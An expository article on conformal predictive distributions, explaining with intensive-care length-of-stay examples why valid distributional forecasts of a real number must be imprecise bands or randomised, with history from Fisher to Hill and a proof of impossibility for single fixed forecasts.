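# Conformal predictive distributions: why valid forecasts of a real-valued quantity must be imprecise

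## Forecasting a number with a distribution, and what makes the forecast valid

A conformal predictive distribution is a forecast of an unknown real number that takes the form of a probability distribution. Its probabilities are right on average for any amount of past data, however small, provided that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means roughly that the order in which they arrived carries no information. This holds whatever the shape of the underlying distribution, even if the forecaster's model of it is badly wrong. However, the forecast is imprecise, because it is either a narrow band of distributions or one member of that band selected by a random number. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) states that predictive distributions of this kind must be imprecise to be valid.

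Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first version of conformal prediction, which outputs sets of plausible values, in the 1990s. *Nonparametric predictive distributions based on conformal prediction* (Vovk, Shen and colleagues, 2017) first defined conformal predictive distributions and worked out the case of least squares regression.

### The task

The forecaster has n past cases. Each case pairs an object x, which is what the forecaster can observe in advance, with a label y, the real number of interest. The task is to forecast the label of a new object. For a patient in intensive care, for example, the object might hold the patient's age, sex and severity of illness, and the label is the length of the stay in days. Henzi, Kleger and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic analysis of COVID-19 patients' individual length of stay*, made such forecasts for Swiss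 intensive care units from information available within 24 hours of admission, to help hospitals allocate scarce beds.

A single number summarises the length of intensive care stays poorly. *Prediction of prolonged length of stay on the intensive care unit* analyses a registry of 108,178 survivors of severe injury. Nearly 80% of them had left intensive care after a week, and the rest formed a long tail to the right. A distribution function F describes the whole distribution by giving, for each y, the probability F(y) that the label is at most y. For the registry, with y in days, F(7) is a little under 0.8. F rises from 0 to 1 as y grows. The quantile at level u is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least u, so the registry's 0.8 quantile is slightly over seven days.

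Suppose the forecast for one patient's length of stay, in days, has F(1) = 0.05, F(2) = 0.25, F(4) = 0.5, F(9) = 0.75 and F(21) = 0.95. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the label with a stated probability, and F gives one at every level. The 50% interval runs from 2 to 9 days and the 90% interval from 1 to 21. F also gives the probability of any event about the label, such as a 25% chance of a stay longer than nine days and a 25% chance of one between four and nine days.

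A 90% interval alone does not determine the rest of the predictive distribution, and different decisions need different parts of it. Suppose a ward must reserve a bed for a fixed number of days, and each day of shortage costs three times as much as a day of idle reservation. The choice with the lowest expected cost is then the 0.75 quantile, here nine days. A different cost ratio would require a different quantile. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* that a predictive distribution also removes the need to run a separate interval method for each level.

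### Exchangeability and the rank argument

Observations are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each is an independent draw from the same distribution, which the forecaster need not know. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, requiring only that the joint distribution of the observations stays the same under every reordering. IID data satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a finite list, which are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an exchangeable example of neither kind. Two values, each 0 or 1, take the combinations (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. Swapping the values leaves these probabilities unchanged, but a first value of 0 raises the probability that the second is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4. Drift breaks exchangeability, as when hospitals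 discharge patients a little earlier every year, so that the latest patient is not interchangeable with the first.

Conformal prediction relies on the fact that, among n+1 exchangeable numbers with no ties, the last to arrive is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1. Given the sorted values, all (n+1)! orders of arrival are equally likely, and exactly n! of them put any given number last. Each number therefore has probability n!/(n+1)! = 1/(n+1) of being last. So the last value is among the k smallest with probability exactly k/(n+1), whatever distribution produced the numbers. If ties are possible, the last value is still no larger than the k-th smallest with probability at least k/(n+1).

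Ranking raw lengths of stay would ignore the objects, so conformal prediction ranks scores instead. Suppose a hospital has a regression model f, fitted on some earlier patients, and 99 further patients whose stays are known. Each of the 99 gets a score equal to the size of the model's error, |y − f(x)|. Together with the new patient's unknown score, these make 100 exchangeable numbers, so the new score is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100. This happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known scores. If that 90th score is 6 days and the model predicts 8 days for the new patient, the conformal prediction set runs from 2 to 14 days.

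For a general error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest past score, where k is (1 − α)(n+1) rounded up, and the guarantee reads

P(the set contains the new label) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument doesn't depend on any property of f. A poor model makes large errors and so produces wide sets, but the sets keep their coverage. Having too few cases also widens the sets. With eight past scores and α = 0.1, the rule calls for the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only valid set is the whole real line. A finite set at 90% coverage requires at least nine cases.

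Setting patients aside for scoring wastes data, and there is a version that avoids it. Fitting the model on all n past cases and then scoring those same cases would not work, because a model usually fits its own training data better than new data, and the new score would tend to rank too high. The remedy is to treat the new case exactly like the old ones. Postulate a value y for the new label, fit the model to all n+1 cases including the postulated one, and compute all n+1 scores. The conformal p-value of y is the share of these scores that are at least as large as the new case's own:

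p(y) = (1 + number of past scores ≥ the new score) / (n+1).

The prediction set contains every y whose p-value exceeds α. When y is the true label, the n+1 cases are exchangeable, and so are their scores if the fitting procedure ignores the order of the data. By the rank argument, the p-value of the true label is then at most α with probability at most α, which gives the same coverage guarantee. In principle the model has to be refitted for every possible y, so practitioners often split the data instead. Conformal predictive distributions are also built by ranking a postulated label among the past ones.

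The guarantee is an average over the past data and the new case together, so it does not promise 90% coverage for elderly patients or any other particular type of patient. It depends on exchangeability, which real data may satisfy only roughly. Allen and colleagues tested several conformal methods on 18 Swiss intensive care units, calibrating on earlier admissions and testing on the most recent quarter (77,312 stays). A split by date does not ensure exchangeability, but overall coverage matched the stated level at every level they tried. Any drift in those years was evidently mild, which is encouraging for this application but is little evidence that drift will be mild in others.

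### When a distribution forecast is calibrated

Interval forecasts are valid if they contain the true label often enough. The corresponding test for a distribution uses the probability integral transform F(Y), which is the forecast function F evaluated at the true label Y. If a patient with the forecast above stays nine days, the transform is 0.75.

Suppose first that F is continuous. The forecast is probabilistically calibrated if F(Y) is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1:

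P(F(Y) ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1.

Stays should fall below the forecast's 10% point in a tenth of cases, below its median in half, and likewise at every other level. Prediction intervals then have the right coverage too. For example, the central 90% interval contains Y when F(Y) lies between 0.05 and 0.95, which happens with probability 0.9 because F(Y) is uniform. A histogram of F(Y) over past forecasts is a common way to check this condition, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). A flat histogram indicates calibration. If forecasts are too narrow, the values pile up at both ends because too many labels land in the tails, and if forecasts are too wide, the values pile up in the middle.

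The probability in this definition is taken over the past data, the new object and the new label. If the forecast were one fixed function, uniformity would determine it completely. Vovk and colleagues prove that when Y has a continuous distribution function, that function is the only increasing Q for which Q(Y) is uniform. A forecast that changes with the data and the object has more freedom, because errors in one case can offset errors in another.

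Many useful forecasts are not continuous. Intensive care units discharge patients at similar times of day and seldom at night, so the distribution of stays jumps at those hours. Any distribution that puts weight only on the labels of past cases also jumps. When F jumps, F(Y) cannot be uniform, even for a perfect forecast. If a stay lasts one day or two days with equal probability, the correct F has F(1) = 0.5 and F(2) = 1, so F(Y) is always 0.5 or 1.

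The definition therefore uses both edges of the jump. Write F(Y−) for the height of the function just to the left of Y. In the example it is 0 or 0.5. A forecast is probabilistically calibrated if, for every u strictly between 0 and 1,

P(F(Y) < u) ≤ u and P(F(Y−) ≤ u) ≥ u.

The upper edge F(Y) may be stochastically larger than a uniform variable and the lower edge F(Y−) stochastically smaller, but not the reverse. Allen and colleagues write "≤ u" in the first probability and "< u" in the second, which is equivalent because the condition must hold at every u. For a continuous forecast, the two edges coincide and the definition requires F(Y) to be uniform.

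Each inequality bounds the probability that Y falls outside a prediction interval on one side. Suppose the interval runs from the α/2 quantile of F to the 1 − α/2 quantile. If Y falls below it, F(Y) is less than α/2, which has probability at most α/2 by the first inequality. If Y falls above it, F(Y−) is at least 1 − α/2, which also has probability at most α/2, by the second inequality. The interval therefore contains Y with probability at least 1 − α, whether or not F has jumps.

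An older definition, which Gneiting and Ranjan use in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), handles jumps with a random number V, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the forecast and the label. It requires F(Y−) + V·(F(Y) − F(Y−)) to be exactly uniform. Any forecast that meets this requirement also satisfies the two inequalities. But the inequalities guarantee only that some V makes the value uniform, and that V may depend on the forecast and the label. This makes them slightly weaker, though they are easier to handle when a forecast has many jumps because they involve no random number.

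### Validity and efficiency

In the literature on conformal predictive distributions, validity means probabilistic calibration. Validity alone is far from enough to make a forecast good. Suppose that half of all patients are mild cases, whose stays are spread evenly between 0 and 5 days, and half are severe, with stays spread evenly between 5 and 25. One forecaster ignores the objects and gives every patient, mild or severe, the same forecast, which is the overall distribution of stays. Each label is drawn from that distribution, so F(Y) is uniform and the forecaster is exactly valid. Weather forecasters call this the climatological forecast.

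A second forecaster looks at the object and issues the distribution for the patient's own group, which is just as valid. The first forecaster's central 80% interval runs from 1 to 21 days for every patient, a width of 20. The second forecaster's runs from 0.5 to 4.5 days for mild cases and from 7 to 23 for severe ones, an average width of 10. The two differ even more on whether a stay exceeds five days. The first forecaster gives this a probability of 50% for every patient, although the patient's group determines the outcome.

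This second virtue is efficiency, or sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it without seeing outcomes, for example by the width of central intervals. Calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery combined the two into one aim, to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a forecaster can always get narrow intervals by being overconfident. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) takes up the definitions of Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery.

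*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes how stronger kinds of calibration relate to one another, but a stricter definition does not by itself rule out the uninformative forecaster. This forecaster gives every patient the overall distribution, so the stays of patients who receive that forecast do follow it. Efficiency has to come from a good model of how labels depend on objects. Conformal methods take such a model as input and add validity.

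The first forecaster also knew the overall distribution exactly, which nobody does in practice. A forecaster with only n past labels can't make even that modest forecast, and the closest valid substitute is already a band.

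## The simplest valid forecast: a band built from past labels alone

Suppose a forecaster knows the lengths of four past stays (2, 3, 5 and 9 days) but nothing about the patients. These labels divide the line into five gaps: below 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 5, from 5 to 9, and above 9. If ties have probability zero, then by the rank argument, the next stay has probability 1/5 of landing in each gap. Vovk and colleagues call the forecast that assigns only these probabilities the Dempster–Hill procedure, after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Bruce Hill. It doesn't specify how the probability is spread within each gap, so its output is a band.

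### The band

The probability F(4) that the next stay lasts at most 4 days includes the full 0.4 from the two gaps below 3. The gap from 3 to 5 has probability 0.2, which could lie entirely above 4 or entirely below it. The forecast for F(4) is therefore the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and the forecast for F(y) is the same for every y between 3 and 5.

In general, write y(1) < … < y(n) for the sorted labels, with y(0) = −∞ and y(n+1) = ∞. For y strictly between y(i) and y(i+1), the band is

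Q(y) = [i/(n+1), (i+1)/(n+1)].

At an observed label y(i), the interval is twice as long, [(i−1)/(n+1), (i+1)/(n+1)]. For example, a postulated stay of exactly 3 days ties with the past stay of 3, so the interval covers both ranks that the tied pair occupies. The whole forecast for the four stays is as follows.

| Value of y (days) | Forecast for F(y) |
|---|---|
| below 2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| exactly 2 | 0 to 0.4 |
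| between 2 and 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| exactly 3 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| between 3 and 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| exactly 5 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| between 5 and 9 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| exactly 9 | 0.6 to 1 |
| above 9 | 0.8 to 1 |

The long intervals at the labels matter little. A continuous function inside the band is at most 0.4 just to the left of 3 and at least 0.4 just to the right, so it must equal 0.4 at 3. The continuous distribution functions inside the band are therefore exactly those that give every gap probability 1/(n+1), as Vovk and colleagues point out.

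Some events have a precise probability. The next stay falls between 2 and 9 days with probability 0.6, because that range consists of three whole gaps. Other events have only a lower and an upper probability. The probability of a stay of more than 7 days is between 0.2 and 0.4. The range from 4 to 10 days contains one whole gap and parts of two others, so the probability that the next stay falls in it is between 0.2 and 0.6.

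Above 9 days the band stays at [0.8, 1] however large y becomes. The top fifth of the probability lies somewhere above 9, but the forecast doesn't locate it more precisely. A stay of more than 100 days has a probability between 0 and 0.2. If stays cannot be negative, the expected stay is at least 3.8 days, the average of the gaps' lower ends, but it has no upper limit. The upper function likewise never falls below 0.2, even at minus 100 days, unless the forecaster adds the knowledge that stays are positive. With n labels, the lower function never rises above n/(n+1) and the upper one never falls below 1/(n+1), so neither is a distribution function, which has to run from 0 to 1.

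This also limits the prediction intervals. The widest bounded interval with labels as endpoints runs from the smallest label to the largest, and it covers the next label with probability (n−1)/(n+1). With four labels, a bounded interval therefore has at most 60% coverage, and 90% coverage takes at least 19 labels.

The band's thickness is 1/(n+1), which is 0.2 for four labels and just under 0.01 for a hundred. The true distribution function can lie well outside the band, because the thickness covers only what the rank argument leaves undetermined, not sampling error. Vovk and colleagues cite the classical result that the forecast's error at y, compared with the true F(y), has a variance of about F(y)(1−F(y))/n. With a hundred labels, the standard deviation at the median is about 0.05, five times the thickness.

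### One function, chosen by a random number

A user who wants a single function can draw a random number τ, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the data, and use it to pick a height within the band. Vovk (2017), in *Universally consistent conformal predictive distributions*, gives the formula. For y between y(i) and y(i+1),

Q(y, τ) = (i + τ)/(n+1),

and at an observed label y(i) the value is (i − 1 + 2τ)/(n+1). If τ comes out at 0.3 for the four stays, the function equals 0.06 below 2 days, then 0.26, 0.46 and 0.66 in the three middle gaps, and 0.86 above 9.

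The value of this function at the next label is exactly uniform between 0 and 1. Let i be the number of past labels below the next one. By the rank argument, i is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n. Adding an independent uniform τ makes i + τ uniform between 0 and n+1, so (i + τ)/(n+1) is uniform between 0 and 1. With four past labels, for example, the value is at most 0.5 if i is 0 or 1, which has probability 2/5, or if i is 2 and τ is at most 0.5, which has probability 1/10, for a total of 0.5. Without τ, the value could only be one of five multiples of 0.2, so it could not be uniform.

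The result still holds when labels are tied. If the next label equals m past labels, the m + 1 tied labels occupy an interval of length (m+1)/(n+1), and the random number τ spreads the value evenly along it. The older definition of calibration for forecasts that jump uses a random number in the same way.

The two forms carry the same information if the user of the random form sees the function for every τ, but in practice that user sees it for only one. Suppose two hospitals with the same four records estimate the probability of a stay longer than seven days. The hospital that draws τ = 0.3 gets 0.34, and the one that draws τ = 0.9 gets 0.22. Neither can tell from its number that four records support no more than "between 0.2 and 0.4". The band shows this range and is the same for everyone with the same data. However, only the random form has exact uniformity. Vovk adds that if the forecaster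 draws a fresh τ for each new case, the values are also independent across cases, so the share of central 90% intervals containing the label converges to 90%.

Even after τ is drawn, the resulting function is not quite a probability distribution. With τ = 0.3 it rises only from 0.06 to 0.86, which leaves probability 0.06 at minus infinity and 0.14 at plus infinity. The missing probability always totals 1/(n+1), so with a few hundred labels neither it nor the choice of τ matters much for most purposes.

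### From Fisher to nonparametric predictive inference

The idea is much older than conformal prediction. Vovk (2020), in *Conformal predictive distributions*, traces it to the fiducial argument of Ronald Fisher, who wanted probability statements about unknown quantities without a prior distribution. Fisher's method rests on a pivot, a quantity whose distribution is the same whatever the unknown parameters are. Fisher's example of 1935 assumes normal data with unknown mean and variance. If ȳ is the average of the past labels and s their standard deviation, then

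t = √(n/(n+1)) · (y − ȳ)/s

has a Student t distribution with n−1 degrees of freedom when y is the next label. Applying that distribution's function to t gives a predictive distribution for y.

For the four stays, Fisher's formula puts the probability of a stay longer than 20 days at about 1%, while the Dempster–Hill band allows anything from 0 to 20%. The formula is this precise because it assumes normality, which also puts about 13% of the probability on stays of negative length. Fisher wanted fiducial statements to have not only correct coverage but also what he called "unique validity". Vovk thinks this insistence, and the paradoxes it led to, may be the main reason many statisticians rejected fiducial inference.

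In 1932 Harold Jeffreys made a prediction without a parametric model. He argued that a third measurement falls between the first two with probability 1/3, since any of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. Fisher did not accept this. Vovk thinks this was partly because Jeffreys used Bayesian language and partly because a rank among three observations is far from continuous. Fisher proposed randomisation in 1935 to make such statements exact, but he never went back to Jeffreys's argument. His nonparametric work in 1939 and 1948 concerned the quantiles of the unknown distribution, not the next observation.

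In 1963 Dempster stated the argument clearly for any number of observations and applied it to future observations. Dempster called the results "direct" probabilities and said they did not seem to have a Bayesian interpretation. According to *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025), the lower and upper probabilities also have a source in Dempster's work. In Dempster's 1967 construction, one picks a gap at random. The lower probability of an event is the chance that the gap lies wholly inside it, and the upper probability is the chance that the gap overlaps it. For a stay of between 4 and 10 days this gives 1/5 and 3/5, as before.

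In 1968 Hill turned the rank argument into an assumption called A(n). Under A(n), once the forecaster has seen n labels, the next one is equally likely to fall in any of the n+1 intervals they form. This is a much stronger statement than the rank argument's conclusion. Suppose stays are spread evenly between 0 and 10 days, and the past stays are 2, 3, 5 and 9. The next stay then falls between 5 and 9 with probability 0.4 and above 9 with probability 0.1. The rank argument's 1/5 is an average over all the sets of four stays that could have occurred. A(n) gives each interval probability 1/5 for the four stays that did occur, as a reasonable belief for someone with hardly any idea of the distribution's shape.

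In 1988 Hill called A(n) simple, coherent and plausible, and suggested that, together with a version that allows ties, it was "the fundamental solution to the problem of induction". Christian Genest and Jack Kalbfleisch replied the same year that the method needed an extension to regression before it could be truly useful. Conformal predictive systems provide that extension by using the objects as well as the labels.

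Frank Coolen, partly in joint work with Thomas Augustin (2004), developed A(n) under the name nonparametric predictive inference, with more modest claims. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) describes the method as using few modelling assumptions to learn from data in the absence of prior knowledge, and as expressing uncertainty through lower and upper probabilities. The band itself is the final forecast. Versions now exist for binary, ordinal, multinomial and right-censored data. In right-censored data, the forecaster knows only that some labels exceed certain values.

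### Can A(n) hold in an ordinary probability model?

Hill wanted A(n) to be a Bayesian position. A Bayesian forecaster has one joint probability model for past and future labels and predicts by conditioning on the past. But Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, reports a result from his 1968 article that A(n) cannot hold exactly in any exchangeable model that is countably additive and gives ties probability zero. Countable additivity is the usual requirement that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up.

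A short argument shows why for n = 1. Under A(1), the second value exceeds the first with probability 1/2, whatever the first value is. The first value is therefore independent of whether it is the smaller or the larger of the two. We can rescale all values to lie between 0 and 1, keeping their order, so that averages exist. The first value then has the same average when it is the smaller as when it is the larger. By exchangeability, these two averages are the average of the smaller value and the average of the larger value, so those must be equal. This is impossible because the larger value always exceeds the smaller.

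A(n) also fails for larger n, because A(2) implies A(1), A(3) implies A(2), and so on. To see the first step, let p be the probability, given the first value, that the second exceeds it. By exchangeability, p is also the probability that the third value exceeds the first. Under A(2), the third value exceeds the first with probability 2/3 if the second did and 1/3 if it did not. So p = 2p/3 + (1−p)/3, which gives p = 1/2, as A(1) states.

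The argument fails if probabilities need only add up over finitely many events. A quantity can then always be positive and still have an average of zero, so the larger and the smaller value can have equal averages. David Lane and William Sudderth used finite additivity in 1978 to show that A(n) for all n is coherent, meaning that no opponent can arrange bets on which the forecaster is sure to lose.

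Hill himself treated A(n) as an approximation, though it is exact for data that have only an order, such as the hardness of rocks, where a rock is harder than any rock it scratches. For measured quantities, Hill gives the example of 100,000 emperor penguins, no two of the same weight, where you have seen every weight but one. Under A(n), the missing weight is equally likely to have any rank. If the heaviest penguin you have seen weighs 1,000 pounds and all the others weigh less than 100, you might feel sure that the missing one is not heavier still, but Hill answers that having seen one such penguin, you may well see another.

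This is fairly persuasive for very large n. But accepting A(n) exactly would also commit you to A(1). If the first penguin weighed 89 pounds, A(1) would give the second an even chance of being heavier. Hill notes that emperor penguins weigh up to about 90 pounds, so nobody who knew that would bet on a heavier one at even odds. He agrees that A(1) is not always reasonable and suggests that small departures from A(n) accumulate as n decreases to 1. That seems right, and it makes A(n) most doubtful as a belief when data are scarce, whereas the coverage guarantee holds at every n.

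Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, avoid the obstacle by giving up exact exchangeability. They use Hill's rule to simulate the data that a study did not collect. After rescaling the labels to lie between 0 and 1, they pick a gap at random, draw a value uniformly within it and add it to the data. They repeat this, with one more gap each time, until the sample is very large, and then compute the quantity of interest, such as the mean. The answers from many such runs form a posterior distribution without a specified prior. They prove that the simulated values become exchangeable in the limit, which is enough for the posterior to exist.

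This requires two assumptions beyond the rank argument: an even spread within each gap and finite limits at both ends. For the four stays, an upper limit of 20 days gives a stay of more than 20 days zero probability, while a limit of 100 days gives it a probability of about 0.18. In a small sample, the simulated posterior for a mean could be quite sensitive to the choice of limits.

### Comparison with Bayesian prediction

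*Conformal predictive distributions with kernels* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2017) compares Bayesian, fiducial and conformal predictive distributions. A Bayesian predictive distribution requires full knowledge of the random mechanism that generates the data, and is calibrated given everything observed so far. Fisher's fiducial distribution requires a parametric family and is calibrated given part of the past. The conformal distribution requires only IID data and is calibrated on average over all possible pasts. The paper leaves the precise statements and proofs for the Bayesian and fiducial cases to later work, but it is plausible that weaker assumptions give a weaker form of calibration.

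Datta and colleagues argue that conformal prediction descends from the tradition of Fisher, Dempster and Hill and is not a disguised form of Bayesian conditioning. Its descent from that tradition is hardly in dispute, since Vovk also presents conformal predictive distributions as a form of fiducial prediction. When there are no objects and the label itself is the score, the conformal p-value changes only at the past labels, which produces exactly Hill's gaps. Datta and colleagues note that giving each gap a probability of 1/(n+1) goes a step beyond the basic prediction set.

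Their case for the second half rests partly on the fact that no countably additive exchangeable model has Hill's probabilities as its conditional probabilities at every n. They describe this as a problem only for repeated updating, but Hill's result is stronger and rules out such a model even for a single n. They also argue that a forecaster who holds these probabilities at every stage is open to a Dutch book, a collection of bets that each look favourable but together lose for certain. They credit this argument to Lane and Sudderth, whom Hill cites for the opposite conclusion. Both claims can be true, because the Dutch book needs infinitely many bets and Hill's notion of coherence concerns only finitely many.

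Datta and colleagues make another argument that applies when there are objects. They take two populations in which the label has the same distribution given the object, with a spread that grows with the object, and let only the mix of objects differ. Split conformal intervals pool the errors of all past cases, so they have different widths in the two populations, even for the same object. A Bayesian forecast from a correct conditional model would not change. This dependence on the mix of objects is a weakness of split conformal intervals for anyone who wants to carry a forecast over to a new population or keep updating it. Datta and colleagues do not question coverage itself, and they recommend conformal methods as a final check on top of a full probability model.

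That recommendation is close to what others already do. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers work that applies conformal prediction to a Bayesian model's output, so that coverage holds even if the model and prior are wrong.

Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, tested a flexible Bayesian method, the Dirichlet process prior, which starts from a guess G at the distribution function and relies more on the data as they accumulate. With the weight they gave G, the forecast at a point y between y(i) and y(i+1) is (i + G(y))/(n+1). This is the randomised formula with G(y) in place of τ, so the Bayesian forecast always lies inside the Dempster–Hill band.

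They simulated 5,000 data sets of 40 observations from each of several true distributions, using a standard normal G. The 90% intervals covered the next observation 92.1% of the time for normal data and 90.6% for skewed data, but only 85.4% for data from the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. By the rank argument, the interval from the second-smallest to the second-largest of 40 labels covers the next one with probability 37/41, or 90.2%, for every continuous distribution, including the Cauchy.

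For any forecast inside the band, the coverage of a central interval can fall short by at most 2/(n+1), here 4.9 percentage points, so the Cauchy result is close to the worst case. The band leaves the last 1/41 of the probability unassigned. The normal guess puts nearly all of it within two or three units of zero, but Cauchy data often land much further out, which causes the shortfall. Cella and Martin conclude that valid prediction requires imprecise probabilities. A simulation with one prior can't establish that for every method, but it does show that a reasonable way of filling in the band can lose the coverage guarantee.

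## Why no single fixed distribution can be exactly valid

The Bayesian forecast in Cella and Martin's simulation lost coverage for Cauchy data. If calibration must be exact, no better choice of a single distribution can remove the need for a band. No fixed rule that turns the n past cases and the new object into a single distribution function F, without drawing a random number, gives a probabilistically calibrated forecast for every exchangeable distribution of the data. This remains true if the data must be independent draws from a continuous distribution.

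The proof does not use objects, because a rule that uses them must also be valid when every patient has the same recorded features, and then only the labels can matter.

### The proof

Suppose we shuffle n+1 fixed, different numbers so that all orders are equally likely, and take the first n as the past labels and the last as the new label Y. If the rule ignores the order of the past labels, only n+1 situations can arise, one for each number that could come last, and each has probability 1/(n+1). Each situation determines F(Y), so the probability that F(Y) is at most u is a multiple of 1/(n+1). If F(Y) were uniform, it would be at most 0.5 with probability 0.5, but with n = 4 this probability must be a multiple of 0.2.

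For example, suppose the five numbers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, each equally likely to come last, and the rule is Fisher's Student t formula. If 2 comes last, the forecast based on the other four has F(2) = 0.17. If 3, 4, 5 or 9 comes last, F(Y) is 0.29, 0.42, 0.55 or 0.98. Three of the five values are below 0.5, so the probability that F(Y) is below 0.5 is 0.6. A different rule could change the five values, but the probability would still be a multiple of 0.2, so it could not be 0.5.

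For forecasts with jumps, calibration is a weaker condition than uniformity, but it still requires F to jump exactly at the new label, by at least 1/(n+1) on average. Calibration requires P(F(Y) < u) ≤ u and P(F(Y−) ≤ u) ≥ u for every u. Of the n+1 possible values of the upper edge F(Y), the k-th smallest must be at least k/(n+1), since otherwise k of the situations would have F(Y) below some u smaller than k/(n+1). Similarly, the k-th smallest lower edge F(Y−) must be at most (k−1)/(n+1). Summing over k, the upper edges exceed the lower edges by at least 1 in total, which gives an average jump of at least 1/(n+1).

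The requirement holds for every list of n+1 numbers, so it also holds on average when the numbers are independent draws from a continuous distribution. But F has at most countably many jumps, and the past labels determine where they are. The new label is drawn independently of the past labels, so it lands on a jump with probability zero, and the average jump at the new label is zero. This contradicts the requirement, so no single F can be exactly valid for all exchangeable distributions.

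A forecaster may reply that patients do not come from a shuffled list, and ask for validity only when the labels are independent draws from a distribution with a density. Then F(Y) must be exactly uniform, since the new label has probability zero of falling on a jump of F. Let g be the probability that F(Y) ≤ u given the n+1 values but not their order. As before, g is a multiple of 1/(n+1). Calibration now requires only that g averages to u over samples, so with n = 4 and u = 0.5, g could perhaps be 0.4 for some samples and 0.6 for others.

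A classical theorem, the completeness of the order statistics, excludes this. If a function of the sorted sample averages to zero under every distribution with a density, it is zero for almost every sample. Applying the theorem to g − u shows that g equals u for almost every sample, which is impossible for u = 0.5 and n = 4. Fraser proves in *Completeness of Order Statistics* that it is enough for the average to be zero under the uniform distributions over finitely many intervals. Exact validity therefore remains impossible even if the forecaster assumes that the true distribution has this form.

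To see why the theorem holds, suppose we take n+1 short, non-overlapping intervals and draw each label by picking interval j with probability p_j and then a point uniformly within it. The average of g − u is then a polynomial in the p_j. If this average is zero for every choice of the p_j, every coefficient must be zero. The coefficient of the product of all the p_j is, up to a constant, the average of g − u over samples with exactly one value in each interval. As the intervals shrink to points, this average becomes the value of g − u at a single sample.

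### Ways around the proof

A rule may use the order in which the past labels arrived. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, point out that validity doesn't require treating the data symmetrically, and that symmetry mainly simplifies the computation. Without symmetry, all (n+1)! orders count separately, and the probability that F(Y) ≤ u is a multiple of 1/(n+1)!. With n = 4 there are 120 orders, so a probability of 0.5 becomes possible, but 0.37 is still impossible because 0.37 × 120 = 44.4 is not a whole number.

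The improvement comes from using the order of the past labels as a hidden source of randomness. Four past labels can arrive in 24 orders, all equally likely whatever the values are. A forecaster can number these orders from 1 to 24 and replace the random number τ with (r − 1/2)/24, where r is the number of the actual order. Then F(Y) takes 120 evenly spaced values, and the probability that it is at most u is within 1/240 of u. With ten past labels and the new one, there are almost 40 million orders, and the error is too small to notice. However, two hospitals with the same records in a different order would issue different forecasts, just as if each had drawn its own τ.

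Extracting a random number from the values themselves, such as from the seconds in a precisely timed stay, does not help. It works well if the seconds are evenly spread, but under some continuous distributions, stays always end in the first half of a minute. The completeness argument applies to every such method, because g must equal u for almost every set of values.

If the labels are normal, a single distribution can be exactly valid. Fisher's forecast is one continuous function that involves no random number, and F(Y) is exactly uniform whatever the unknown mean and variance. This doesn't contradict the 0.6 in the example above, because under a normal model the deviations of g from u cancel out across samples. For u = 0.5, the cancellation comes from symmetry. Fisher's median is the average of the past labels, so F(Y) ≤ 0.5 exactly when the new label is no larger than the average of all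 n+1 labels. Most values lie below the average in a sample with a long right tail, such as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and above it in a sample with a long left tail. Normal data produce the two kinds of sample equally often.

Fisher's predictive distribution is not exactly valid for every distribution of stays. If stays follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, then with four past stays the new stay is at most Fisher's median with probability 1 − (4/5)^4, or about 0.59, instead of the 0.5 that validity requires. The error grows with more data, as the probability rises towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

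According to Vovk, Fisher's forecast is a conformal predictive distribution that uses the normal model instead of the IID assumption and the label as its own score. The normal model has much more symmetry. Given the sum and the sum of squares of n+1 normal labels, the sample is equally likely to be anywhere on a sphere. The sphere has infinitely many points, whereas the IID assumption gives only (n+1)! orderings of a list, so the forecast distribution's value at the true label can be exactly uniform without an extra random number.

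The same is true in regression. Tibshirani and colleagues go through the textbook case, in which labels are a linear function of the object plus normal noise of constant variance. Let ŷ be the least squares prediction for the new object, σ̂ the estimated standard deviation of the noise, and h a number that grows as the object moves away from the past ones. Then

t = (y − ŷ) / (σ̂ √(1 + h))

has a Student t distribution when y is the true label, with n − d degrees of freedom if the model has d coefficients. This holds for every value of the new object, which is more than a conformal band can promise. Vovk describes an extension by Peter McCullagh to noise of any known shape. A precise, exactly calibrated forecast is therefore possible when the forecaster knows the shape of the noise and lacks only a few parameters.

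The normal assumption has to hold exactly, though. Suppose the forecaster allows that a share t of the labels, from 0 to 1%, comes from some other distribution with a density. The average of g − u is a polynomial in t, so if it is zero for every t up to 0.01, it is zero for every t, including t = 1, where all labels come from the other distribution. Since that distribution is arbitrary, the completeness theorem applies again and no rule is exactly calibrated. Fisher's forecast would still be nearly right with 1% contamination, so this argument rules out only exact calibration.

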